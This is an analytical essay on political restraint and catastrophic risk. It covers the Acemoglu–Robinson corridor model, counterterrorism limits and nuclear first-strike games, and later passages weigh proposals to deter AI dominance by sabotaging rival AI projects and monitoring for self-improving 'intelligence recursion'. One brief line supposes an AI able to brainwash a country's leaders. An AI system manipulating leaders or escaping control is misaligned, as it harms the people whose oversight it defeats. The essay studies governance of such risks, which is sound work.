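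Acemoglu and Robinson map countries by the power of the state and of society, and name the regions after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's image of the state. A Despotic Leviathan dominates its society. An Absent Leviathan can't keep order, so the strong dominate the weak. In the corridor between them, a Shackled Leviathan can enforce the law but has to answer to its citizens. The corridor widens as state and society grow stronger, so a country where both are strong has more room for error.

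### A contest with three outcomes

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model this idea as a game between the elite that controls the state and the rest of society. Each player has a capacity between 0 and 1. The state's capacity is its ability to tax, administer and enforce, and society's is its ability to organize. Both cost money to build and decay if neglected. The two sides fight over the country's income, for example through an election, a strike or a civil war, and the winner takes all of it. Greater capacity makes a side more likely to win, but luck also matters.

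The results follow from two assumptions. The first is that extra capacity is most valuable when state and society are evenly matched, because a small improvement is then most likely to change who wins. The second is that capacity is harder to build from a low level, since a country's first tax office or trade union is harder to set up than its tenth.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a little extra capacity is worth 1 minus the gap between the two sides' capacities. Its upkeep is 0.3, plus the shortfall if a side's capacity is below 0.3. A side grows if the value exceeds the upkeep and shrinks if it doesn't.

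If society starts at 0.2 and the state at 0.7, the gap is 0.5, so extra capacity is worth 0.5 to each. Extra capacity costs the state 0.3 and society 0.4, so both grow until they reach 1. If society starts at 0.1 instead, extra capacity is worth 0.4 but costs society 0.5. Society stops investing and falls to zero. The state settles at 0.7, because more capacity would no longer be worth the cost.

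| Case | Society at the start | State at the start | Society at the end | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society fairly weak | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Society slightly weaker | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| State very weak | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| State very weak, then a war adds 0.2 to it | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Society fairly weak, then a war adds 0.2 to the state | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

The full model has the same three stable outcomes, which the paper calls weak, despotic and inclusive. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy of Weak States*, matches them with the Absent, Despotic and Shackled Leviathans. The same war can move one country out of the weak outcome and push another into the despotic one. The inclusive state ends up with more capacity than the despotic state, because a ruler without a serious opponent has less reason to keep investing.

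The middle is stable because a side that falls slightly behind works to catch up. If a shock knocks society from 1 down to 0.8, extra capacity is still worth 0.8 to it and takes only 0.3 to build, so it rebuilds. In *The Buckling World Hypothesis*, by contrast, any small lead grows once technology passes the threshold. The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about how people respond to falling behind, and neither includes a test of its assumption.

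Both sides gain equally from a little extra capacity, so if their costs are also equal, the side that is behind grows no faster than the leader. It catches up only because capacity is capped at 1, which stops the leader from growing further.

Acemoglu and Robinson also find that if both sides care enough about the future, the two extremes stop being stable and every starting point leads to the middle. Presumably a weak side then finds rebuilding worthwhile despite the great effort it takes. Rulers who may be out of office next year and activists who may be in prison by then have less reason to be so patient.

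State and society still compete in the middle, "inclusive" outcome. When both capacities are at 1, each side wins half the time and the loser gets nothing. The equations don't require the struggle to be peaceful, and a single violent round could be disastrous if either side had weapons that could devastate civilization.

### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with countries they consider to have been fairly similar around 1600. In Switzerland, three cantons swore in 1291 to defend one another and to reject any judge who had bought the office or came from outside. The Habsburg threat pushed these independent communities to pool more of their power, but their assemblies kept control of it.

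War led to a stronger state in Prussia but not in Montenegro. Prussia's ruler, Frederick William, wanted a stronger army after the Thirty Years War. In 1653 he persuaded the nobles of Brandenburg to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years in return for exempting them from tax. His own officials collected the money, which allowed him to start building a bureaucracy. He later taxed his subjects without the consent of their representative assemblies and had leading opponents arrested. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans continually but never accepted a state strong enough to tax them. They revolted when Prince Danilo tried to tax them in 1853, and a member of one clan assassinated him in 1860.

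These histories fit the model, but so would histories in which war had other effects. Testing the model would require measuring each country's starting position before looking at the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson call it only "plausible" that Prussia began in or near the region that leads to an inclusive state.

Their evidence that restraint produces stronger states is also weak. They estimate that taxes took about 10 percent of national income in Switzerland in 1860, compared with 5 percent in Prussia. But the recorded Swiss figure is 1.8 percent, which covers only the central government. They infer the rest from data beginning in 1965, in which cantons and towns collect a large share of taxes. Switzerland may still have taxed more than Prussia, since local taxes only twice as large as central ones would have brought its total to 5.4 percent. Even so, the ability to collect taxes doesn't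 necessarily help a government find someone who is growing a pathogen.

### Twelve countries on one map

The July 2026 study *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* tries to supply the missing measurements. It uses four language models to score twelve countries by decade, at a total cost of about $15. For each decade, a model first lists the events and trends that strengthened or weakened the state and society. It is also given the country's earlier scores, and then scores both state and society from 0 to 10 on a fixed scale.

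India's path begins in 1885 with a strong colonial state, and society gradually catches up. Lebanon and Somalia end with societies much stronger than their states. Zambia was expected to have a state that existed mainly on paper, but the models' scores place it in the corridor, and the reason given is its multiparty democracy since 1991. Chile leaves the corridor with the coup of 1973 and returns after 1990. Chile matters most here because its history shows, even without the scores, that a country can recover from despotism.

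The scores are weak evidence for the theory because the models already had information about the book. The prompt names the book as the source of the map, and a model's sample reply about Britain in the 1830s cites Acemoglu and Robinson's use of that period as an example of life in the corridor.

The study also compares one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert judgments about political systems. For China, the society scores have a rank correlation of 0.89 with V-Dem's measure of civil society, but this falls to 0.66 for changes from one decade to the next. For Britain, the correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.21. Changes in state power show almost no agreement for most countries, partly because the V-Dem measure covers control of territory, which barely changes in an established state. V-Dem's data were probably in the models' training data, so even close agreement would be weak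 evidence that the scores are accurate.

Agreement among the four models is moderate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, it is 0.66 for changes in society's power and 0.68 for changes in the state's. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. For state power in India, agreement is only 0.16.

Better scores would not settle whether the corridor is stable, because the study picks countries to illustrate the book's categories and draws the corridor's edges only as a rough guide. A proper test would compare many countries that suffered similar shocks and check whether those near the middle tended to return there.

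### Advanced AI and the corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Governments could use it to watch people much more cheaply. An AI system could monitor footage from every street camera continuously, whereas police now mostly review recordings after someone reports a crime. AI agents could also replace officials who use their own judgment, which would concentrate decisions in the hands of whoever controls the system.

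Cheap monitoring would change how laws work in practice. Drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police usually ignore it. When Tesla's driving software copied the habit, regulators could see every violation, and the company had to recall the software in 2022. Bullock and colleagues worry that enforcing laws this perfectly against people would be oppressive, although it might also force governments to repeal bad laws.

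Private groups could use the same technology to evade state control, for example by creating false identities and complicated financial structures or by coordinating thousands of AI agents. If these abilities spread faster among private groups than in government, the state could lose the ability to govern. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate whether this effect would outweigh the power the state gains from the technology.

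To keep a country in the corridor, they recommend:

- privacy technology that lets people take part in digital life without exposing all their data
- AI systems whose decisions outsiders can inspect, with human officials supervising them
- new ways for citizens to deliberate and give governments feedback
- updated rules for private AI users, including stronger action against monopolies
- trials of new institutions on a small scale, before a crisis makes them necessary

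One existing example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users add corrections to posts. The algorithm favors notes that people with opposing political views both find useful, and anyone can inspect the code. But the company that owns the network can change or remove the feature, so it would be a poor check on the company itself.

Bullock and colleagues propose these safeguards but don't test or model them. We can judge them roughly using the contest between state and society. Suppose both sides have reached 1 in the simplified version, and AI cuts the state's maintenance cost from 0.3 to 0.2. This changes nothing by itself because the state is already at its ceiling. But if AI also removes that ceiling, the state keeps growing until it is about 0.8 ahead. Once the gap passes 0.7, society no longer finds it worthwhile to keep up and collapses.

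By this reasoning, the most useful safeguards are ones that strengthen society as AI strengthens the state. Privacy tools and independent means of organizing would do that even under a hostile government. Human supervision of official AI systems helps only if the supervisors can refuse orders. AI could also weaken society directly. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If machines did most of the work, a strike would be a much weaker threat.

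Treating everyone outside the state as "society" is a problem because a trade union, an AI company and a person building a bomb are all private actors, but only some of them help citizens hold a government to account. Privacy tools that protect an opposition party can also protect a plotter. Bullock and colleagues suggest allowing officials to override this protection in well-defined circumstances, which leaves open who would define those circumstances and what would happen to an official who ignored them.

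### Negarchy and a restrained world authority

A country in the corridor can still suffer an attack from abroad. The political theorist Daniel Deudney applies the idea of mutual restraint to relations between states. In anarchy, no authority keeps order, while in a hierarchy, order comes from subordination. Deudney calls a third arrangement "negarchy", in which order comes mainly from mutual restraints, according to a review published by the Carnegie Council.

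In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that to be secure, people have always had to avoid both anarchy and hierarchy, because a foreign army and a domestic despot can each destroy them. In his account, the area that needs a common order grows as weapons reach further. He concludes that nuclear weapons have made a mutually restraining world government necessary, and that political liberty can't survive without new kinds of global union.

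*The Philadelphian system* (1995) uses the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as its historical example. The states gave up waging war on one another but kept their own governments and militias. The federal government had its own powers, divided among Congress, the president and the courts. The Union therefore fell between an alliance of fully independent countries and a single centralized state.

The arrangement lasted an encouraging 74 years, but it ended in a civil war that killed roughly 2 percent of the population. It also protected slavery throughout those years, so mutual restraint among governments did not guarantee their people's liberty.

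A world authority on this pattern might inspect laboratories and destroy illegal weapons, while its member states kept their own courts, police and taxes. The member states would also control its budget and appoint its inspectors for limited terms. Bostrom's argument requires only that somebody can settle the most serious conflicts, and such an authority could do that without the unlimited power of a single dominant state.

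When eleven American states tried to leave the union, the others stopped them by force. If a weapon could kill billions, a country that left a union of countries and closed its laboratories to inspectors would endanger everyone. The authority would need enough force to prevent that, or members willing to supply it. The hardest design problem is that a force able to defeat any rebellious member might also be able to defeat the members trying to restrain it, unless they contributed the troops and could withdraw them.

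### Legal limits that help to catch attackers

Dragu and Polborn (2014), in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, use a formal model to show that a legal limit on the police can sometimes make a society safer as well as freer.

The model has three players. An elected leader chooses how much repression to use, such as ethnic profiling or surveillance of religious groups. A community that potential terrorists come from chooses how much to help, for example by discouraging extremists or reporting suspicious behavior. A voter then sees whether an attack has happened and decides whether to re-elect the leader. Repression and help both reduce the risk of an attack, but repression makes the community less willing to help.

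The leader and the community choose at the same time because counterterrorism operations are secret. The leader knows that repression discourages help, but the community reacts to the repression it expects, so secretly using a little less would not win extra help. The leader therefore has no reason to hold back. Voters make this worse when they punish leaders for failing to prevent attacks. Dragu and Polborn cite a study of more than 800 elections, which found that an attack with at least one casualty raised the probability of a change of government by about 20 percent.

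If s is the amount of repression, i is the amount of help and p is the probability of an attack, the full effect of a little more repression is

dp/ds = ∂p/∂s + (∂p/∂i)(di/ds)

The term ∂p/∂s is the direct effect, which is negative because repression stops some attacks. The product after it is the effect of losing help, which is positive. More repression makes an attack more likely if the lost help would have prevented more attacks than the added repression does.

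Suppose the risk of an attack is 20 percent without repression, each unit of repression directly cuts it by 1 percentage point, and the leader would choose 10 units. The table compares that choice with a legal limit of 8 units.

| Added risk from lost help, per unit of repression | Attack risk with no repression | With a limit of 8 units | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 20% | 16.8% | 16% |
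| 1.5 points | 20% | 24% | 25% |

The limit makes everyone safer if lost help adds 1.5 points, but somewhat less safe if it adds only 0.6. Dragu and Polborn prove that some limit always makes the leader better off overall, but this counts the cost of the repression as well as the risk of an attack, so the risk itself could rise or fall. Accepting a slightly higher risk of an ordinary attack in return for much less repression may be sensible, but if one attack could kill billions, the risk matters far more than the cost of the police.

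The limit also has to be public and believable, because the community won't become more helpful if it expects officials to break the law in secret. Someone other than the leader should set it. Dragu and Polborn find that when voters demand more security, an unrestrained leader may make attacks more likely, but that this never happens if the limit adjusts optimally to the new demand.

### If one missed attacker is fatal

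All these models of restraint face the objection that a country can be free, stable and well governed and still miss one attacker in ten. Acemoglu and Robinson's model contains no attackers, and Dragu and Polborn's assumes that the country survives an attack and holds its next election. If the first successful attack ends civilization, a state restrained enough not to endanger its citizens may be unable to protect them.

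Removing restraints on the police does not necessarily stop more attacks, because frightened people may report fewer plots. Suppose, using invented figures, that restrained police stop 90 percent of plots on their own, and neighbors, colleagues or relatives report half of the rest in time. Together they stop 95 percent. If unrestrained police stop 94 percent on their own but frighten people into reporting only a tenth of the rest, the total is 94.6 percent. At these reporting rates, unrestrained police would have to stop more than about 94.4 percent on their own before removing the restraints made anyone safer.

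There is some evidence that this kind of help matters. Dragu and Polborn cite surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain, whose willingness to cooperate depended mainly on whether they considered the authorities' methods legitimate. They also cite studies of Israel, Spain, India and other countries where repression harmed security. But these studies concern ordinary terrorism, where attackers often have sympathizers who can turn against them. Help is also useless if the authorities ignore it, as the Japanese police did for too long after neighbors complained about the smell from Aum Shinrikyo's building.

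Higher stakes can strengthen the case for limits as well as weaken it. A leader who fears a catastrophe will use far more repression than one who fears a car bomb. Dragu and Polborn assume that each extra measure prevents fewer attacks than the one before, so the last and harshest measures may prevent few further attacks while still alienating people. Ruling out only those measures could then reduce the danger.

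That argument fails if most of the protection comes from closing the last gap in coverage. If the unrestrained police in the example could stop 99 percent of plots, they would easily outperform the restrained police and their helpers.

How much help people can give also depends on the weapon. If five people spend a year growing a pathogen, their landlords, suppliers or families may notice, and one of the five may lose their nerve. Someone who makes a bomb from glass and a battery in an afternoon may never arouse suspicion. A community's goodwill does almost nothing to stop that person, so the only remaining reason to restrain the police is the danger the police themselves pose.

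## Several powers restraining one another

Countries that keep their own police in check can still destroy one another. A world ruler could end that danger but would have no foreign rivals, and such rivals have helped bring down tyrannies. Nobody would need a world ruler if several powers could keep the peace among themselves and stop individuals from using the worst weapons.

### A first-strike game

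In Bostrom's "safe first strike", whichever nuclear power strikes first survives. A simple game shows why two states that both want peace might still fight. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A strikes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by striking. If A is sure that B will strike, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by striking. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both sides wait and one in which both strike, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

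Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability p. Waiting is then worth 3p to A on average, and striking is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Waiting is better for A only if p is above one half. That threshold depends on how well a state does by striking a rival that waits.

| Payoff for striking a rival that waits | Waiting pays if the rival waits with probability above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 50% |
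| 2.5 | 67% |
| 4 | Waiting never pays |

The payoff of 0.5 represents a rival with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Suppose A normally puts p at 60 percent, and a false alarm lowers it to 40 percent. A would attack in the original game, but if B has a secure second strike, A still waits, and its confidence can recover once somebody finds the error. A secure second strike therefore helps peace survive ordinary shocks.

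At a payoff of 4, striking is better whatever the rival does, so both sides strike and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Bostrom suggests this could happen, for example, if new manufacturing or energy technology made natural resources much more valuable. A nuclear attack might then bring large economic gains as well as safety from the other side.

The payoff of 2.5 poses a less obvious danger. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. War is risk-dominant here, even though both states do better at peace. Dam notes in *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) that earlier researchers found the same result in a two-player model of the Cold War.

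Peace is harder to sustain in this game when there are more powers. Suppose A has eight rivals, as each of today's nine nuclear states might. Suppose also that an attack by any of them would be equally bad, and that A could disarm all eight at once. If the rivals decide independently, waiting is better for A than attacking only if each rival is at least 92 percent likely to wait, or 86 percent with secure second strikes. The real problem is smaller because some nuclear states, such as Britain and France, have no reason to fear each other.

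A state may also have enemies or protectors it doesn't know about. Dam models an agent that has found one opponent and can't be sure who else is there, a problem best known from stories about civilizations in space. In one example, the opponent is certain to keep attacking. If nobody else intervenes, the agent survives an average of 2.63 out of three periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen party might punish the agent for striking, or help it if it held back.

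Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most about 45 percent, a limit that falls to about 4 percent over 200 further periods. The proof shows that nobody can justify a first strike by studying the opponent alone, unless every other course would certainly be fatal. It doesn't show that striking is usually a mistake, because it lets unseen parties behave in whatever way is worst for the agent's choice.

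### What made nuclear retaliation secure

Both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s. Before then, according to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more toward hitting the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis.

Some ways of protecting nuclear weapons created new dangers. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but a country with enough of them to be sure of retaliating might also be able to destroy the other side's silos first. Submarines were better because an attacker had almost no chance of destroying the whole fleet at the start of a war. In 1985 the Soviet Union added truck-mounted missiles, which were also harder to hit than silos.

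The political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI will end this protection, though many people expect it to, perhaps by finding the submarines or making missile defense reliable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND, he argues that a disarming strike would have to work the first time, without a test against the real enemy. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the biggest worry.

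Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

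If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would not let one country conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, which makes a strategic monopoly less likely. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government might attack because it expects a rival's AI program to succeed, even if that expectation is wrong.

North Korea also shows a drawback of this kind of peace, since some of the powers at peace can be tyrannies. But a tyranny in one country is much easier to escape or outlast than one that covers the world.

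### The plan of 1946

The United States proposed an alternative to nuclear rivalry while it was still the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The authority would license and inspect other nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

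The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy the bombs and then work out the controls, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

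Neither order was safe for both sides. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own program while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that other countries were not building bombs. Having each side give up a little at a time might have reduced the problem. But Stalin wanted a bomb and probably would not have accepted any plan that prevented him from getting one.

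Later, much less ambitious agreements achieved more. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine countries have them today, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and international inspectors then checked its account. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to confirm what the other had done.

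In these successes, the governments wanted the agreement to work, and the inspectors had large objects to count. Inspectors had much less success in Iraq and North Korea, whose governments wanted the weapons. Inspectors can warn other countries, but those countries still have to decide how to respond.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If a lead in AI threatened to overturn nuclear deterrence, rivals might try to stop the leader in time. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or attack targets unrelated to AI.

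For the threat to work, each state has to notice when a rival goes too far. The proposal's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. States could look for signs of this by spying, by tracking chips and data centers, or by agreeing to inspections. The proposal also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing on an order of responses in which warnings come before missile strikes.

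MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it relies on making the project fail rather than on revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They point out that the threat can deter a rival even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage.

One objection is that a state has little to lose by racing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its program as by having it sabotaged. To see why this is serious, suppose world dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. Racing is then worthwhile whenever the project has more than a 5 percent chance of escaping sabotage.

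The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, doubts that saboteurs could make failure that likely. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains, engineers whose training run goes wrong can restart it from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

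Harsher punishment would make racing less attractive. If a sabotaged state also lost 50 from attacks, it would need more than a 37 percent chance of success for racing to be worthwhile. But MIRI warns that threats of this kind are much more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to accept inspection would reveal its intentions. These effects would delay a monopoly and give other states warning, but would not by themselves prevent it.

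Another objection is that rivals may not see each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are a poor guide to progress. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress could also come too suddenly for spies to report in time, or in one of many laboratories that nobody was watching. The spying itself could raise tensions, since a spy who checks on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

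A false alarm could start a war. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and concluding that China is about to build superintelligence. If each of two rivals had a 2 percent chance a year of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 33 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals time to react. They also argue that the line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive, but no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because activity inside a guarded data center is much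 harder to detect than a blackout.

MIRI therefore proposes drawing the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centers that house large numbers of them. These sites are easier to monitor, but stopping work there would also delay useful AI.

Other critics question whether one country could pull far enough ahead to justify the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Oscar Delaney cite estimates that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. That is possible, but the threats would then depend on spotting a small lead just before it became decisive.

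Even a successful system of threats could become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence because it would slow both sides down, but warns that AI projects may become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missile strikes as the only threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side must be able to see enough of the other's AI projects and sabotage them effectively enough, and that states could deliberately improve both abilities.

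Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can verify each other's AI projects well enough to support a more stable arrangement. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would create most of these dangers with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that threats are better than other ways of avoiding such a race.

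*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite, that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

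The disagreement is partly about whether AI projects, like submarines, are stabilizing when they are hard to attack. Submarines stabilized the Cold War because neither side could destroy the other's fleet, but MAIM requires AI projects to remain easy to attack. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, a country can safely come second, and protecting everyone's data centers removes a reason to strike early. But if superintelligence would let its owner disarm every rival, a well-protected project threatens all of them, and keeping it vulnerable may be their only defense.

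### The weakest of 195 states

Deterrence between governments does not stop the apocalyptic residual. Fearon expects the worst security problems from AI to come from individuals and small groups with weapons of mass destruction, rather than from wars between great powers.

Each government would therefore have to catch the attackers within its own borders. Suppose a single attack could devastate civilization, and each of 195 states has a 99.9 percent chance of preventing one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.999 to the power of 195, or about 82 percent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 18 percent a year.

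| Yearly reliability | Chance of a failure in a year | Chance of a failure in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| All 195 states at 99.9% | 18% | 86% |
| 194 states at 99.9%, one at 90% | 26% | 95% |
| 194 states at 99.999%, one at 90% | 10% | 66% |
| All 195 states at 99.999% | 0.2% | 2% |

In the third row, almost all the danger comes from one country. Its neighbors could spend any amount on their own police without reducing the total risk much further, so they would do better to spend the money helping that country.

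The calculation assumes an attack is equally likely in Tuvalu and the United States. Countries with few laboratories and specialists would see fewer attempts, which lowers the total. But attackers could also move to wherever the police are weakest, which raises it.

States can pressure a government that is able but unwilling to police its laboratories, but pressure can't give a government skills it lacks. If the unwilling government has nuclear weapons, the second-strike forces that prevent war also prevent other countries from safely forcing it to accept inspectors. Deterrence between states can therefore make Type 1 dangers harder to control.

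### A treaty, a dominant state or a limited authority

States could respond with a treaty, submit to one dominant state, or create an authority that deals with a single danger. Each option is better at some tasks than others.

| | Attack by a major power | State that won't police itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspection | Others get a warning | Can refuse to join | Members cheat or leave |
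| Dominant state | It can forbid attacks by others | It can force weak states to comply, but not nuclear powers | Nobody can restrain the dominant state |
| Authority for one danger | It can control the weapon or its ingredients | It can cut off supplies | It is too weak to enforce its rules, or it expands its powers |

A treaty works in the first-strike game by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Suppose striking a rival that waits has a payoff of 4, so that both sides attack without a treaty. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of discovering the preparations in time, and discovery cuts the attacker's payoff to 0.5, the average payoff from striking a waiting rival falls to 2.25. This is less than the 3 a state gets from peace, so both sides waiting is an equilibrium again, although each must still be about 57 percent confident that the other will wait. If inspectors discover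 the preparations 90 percent of the time, 32 percent confidence is enough.

Bostrom wants such inspections to be as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that nobody rebuilds a nuclear weapon. Governments might accept that for missiles, but it is harder to accept for AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often nearly identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Structured transparency could reduce the problem by letting inspectors learn only whether somebody had broken a rule.

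Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have a reason to join because outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. The cartel would make later agreements easier to verify but would not by itself limit what anyone builds.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before each increase. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

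A yardstick can help inspectors but can't replace them, because a laboratory could leave its most capable model out of the measurements. To verify the limits, outsiders would have to confirm which models a laboratory had trained and test them independently. The agreement would also need government backing to bind laboratories that had not signed. Frelinger and Mueller's plan needs no such verification because it sets no limits on AI, but it also gives a country no assurance about what its rivals are building.

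A dominant state could act faster than the members of a treaty. Bostrom says this would be enough for stabilization, and his hypothesis doesn't require the methods to be fully legitimate. However, if Fearon is right, even a much stronger country couldn't safely impose its rules on a nuclear power that refused them unless it had a reliable way to disarm that power. Having that ability makes a first strike tempting, so rivals who expected the country to gain it would have reason to attack before it did. Dominance might therefore bring safety only after a very dangerous transition, and the rest of the world would then depend on the goodwill of one government.

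Countries would give up much less to an authority limited to one danger. Baruch's plan, an early example, would have controlled uranium but not armies, taxes or elections. Buterin's more recent proposal would require three bodies to approve the use of AI chips every week. For pathogens, a similar authority could certify DNA suppliers, inspect high-risk laboratories and pay for police work in countries that can't afford it. If its members supplied its money and any troops, as in Deudney's negarchy, they could also withdraw them.

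Such an authority could often enforce its rules without using force. Members would stop supplying DNA synthesizers, specialized chips or nuclear fuel to a country that refused inspection, which would hurt its industry and make the weapon harder to build there. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accept inspections and agree not to build nuclear weapons. North Korea left that treaty anyway, so the loss has to be large enough to matter to the government concerned.

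Cutting off supplies also requires the main producers to cooperate. Advanced chips come from a handful of companies, so a few governments could enforce a ban. DNA has more suppliers, and one large country outside the agreement could sell it to everyone the authority had excluded.
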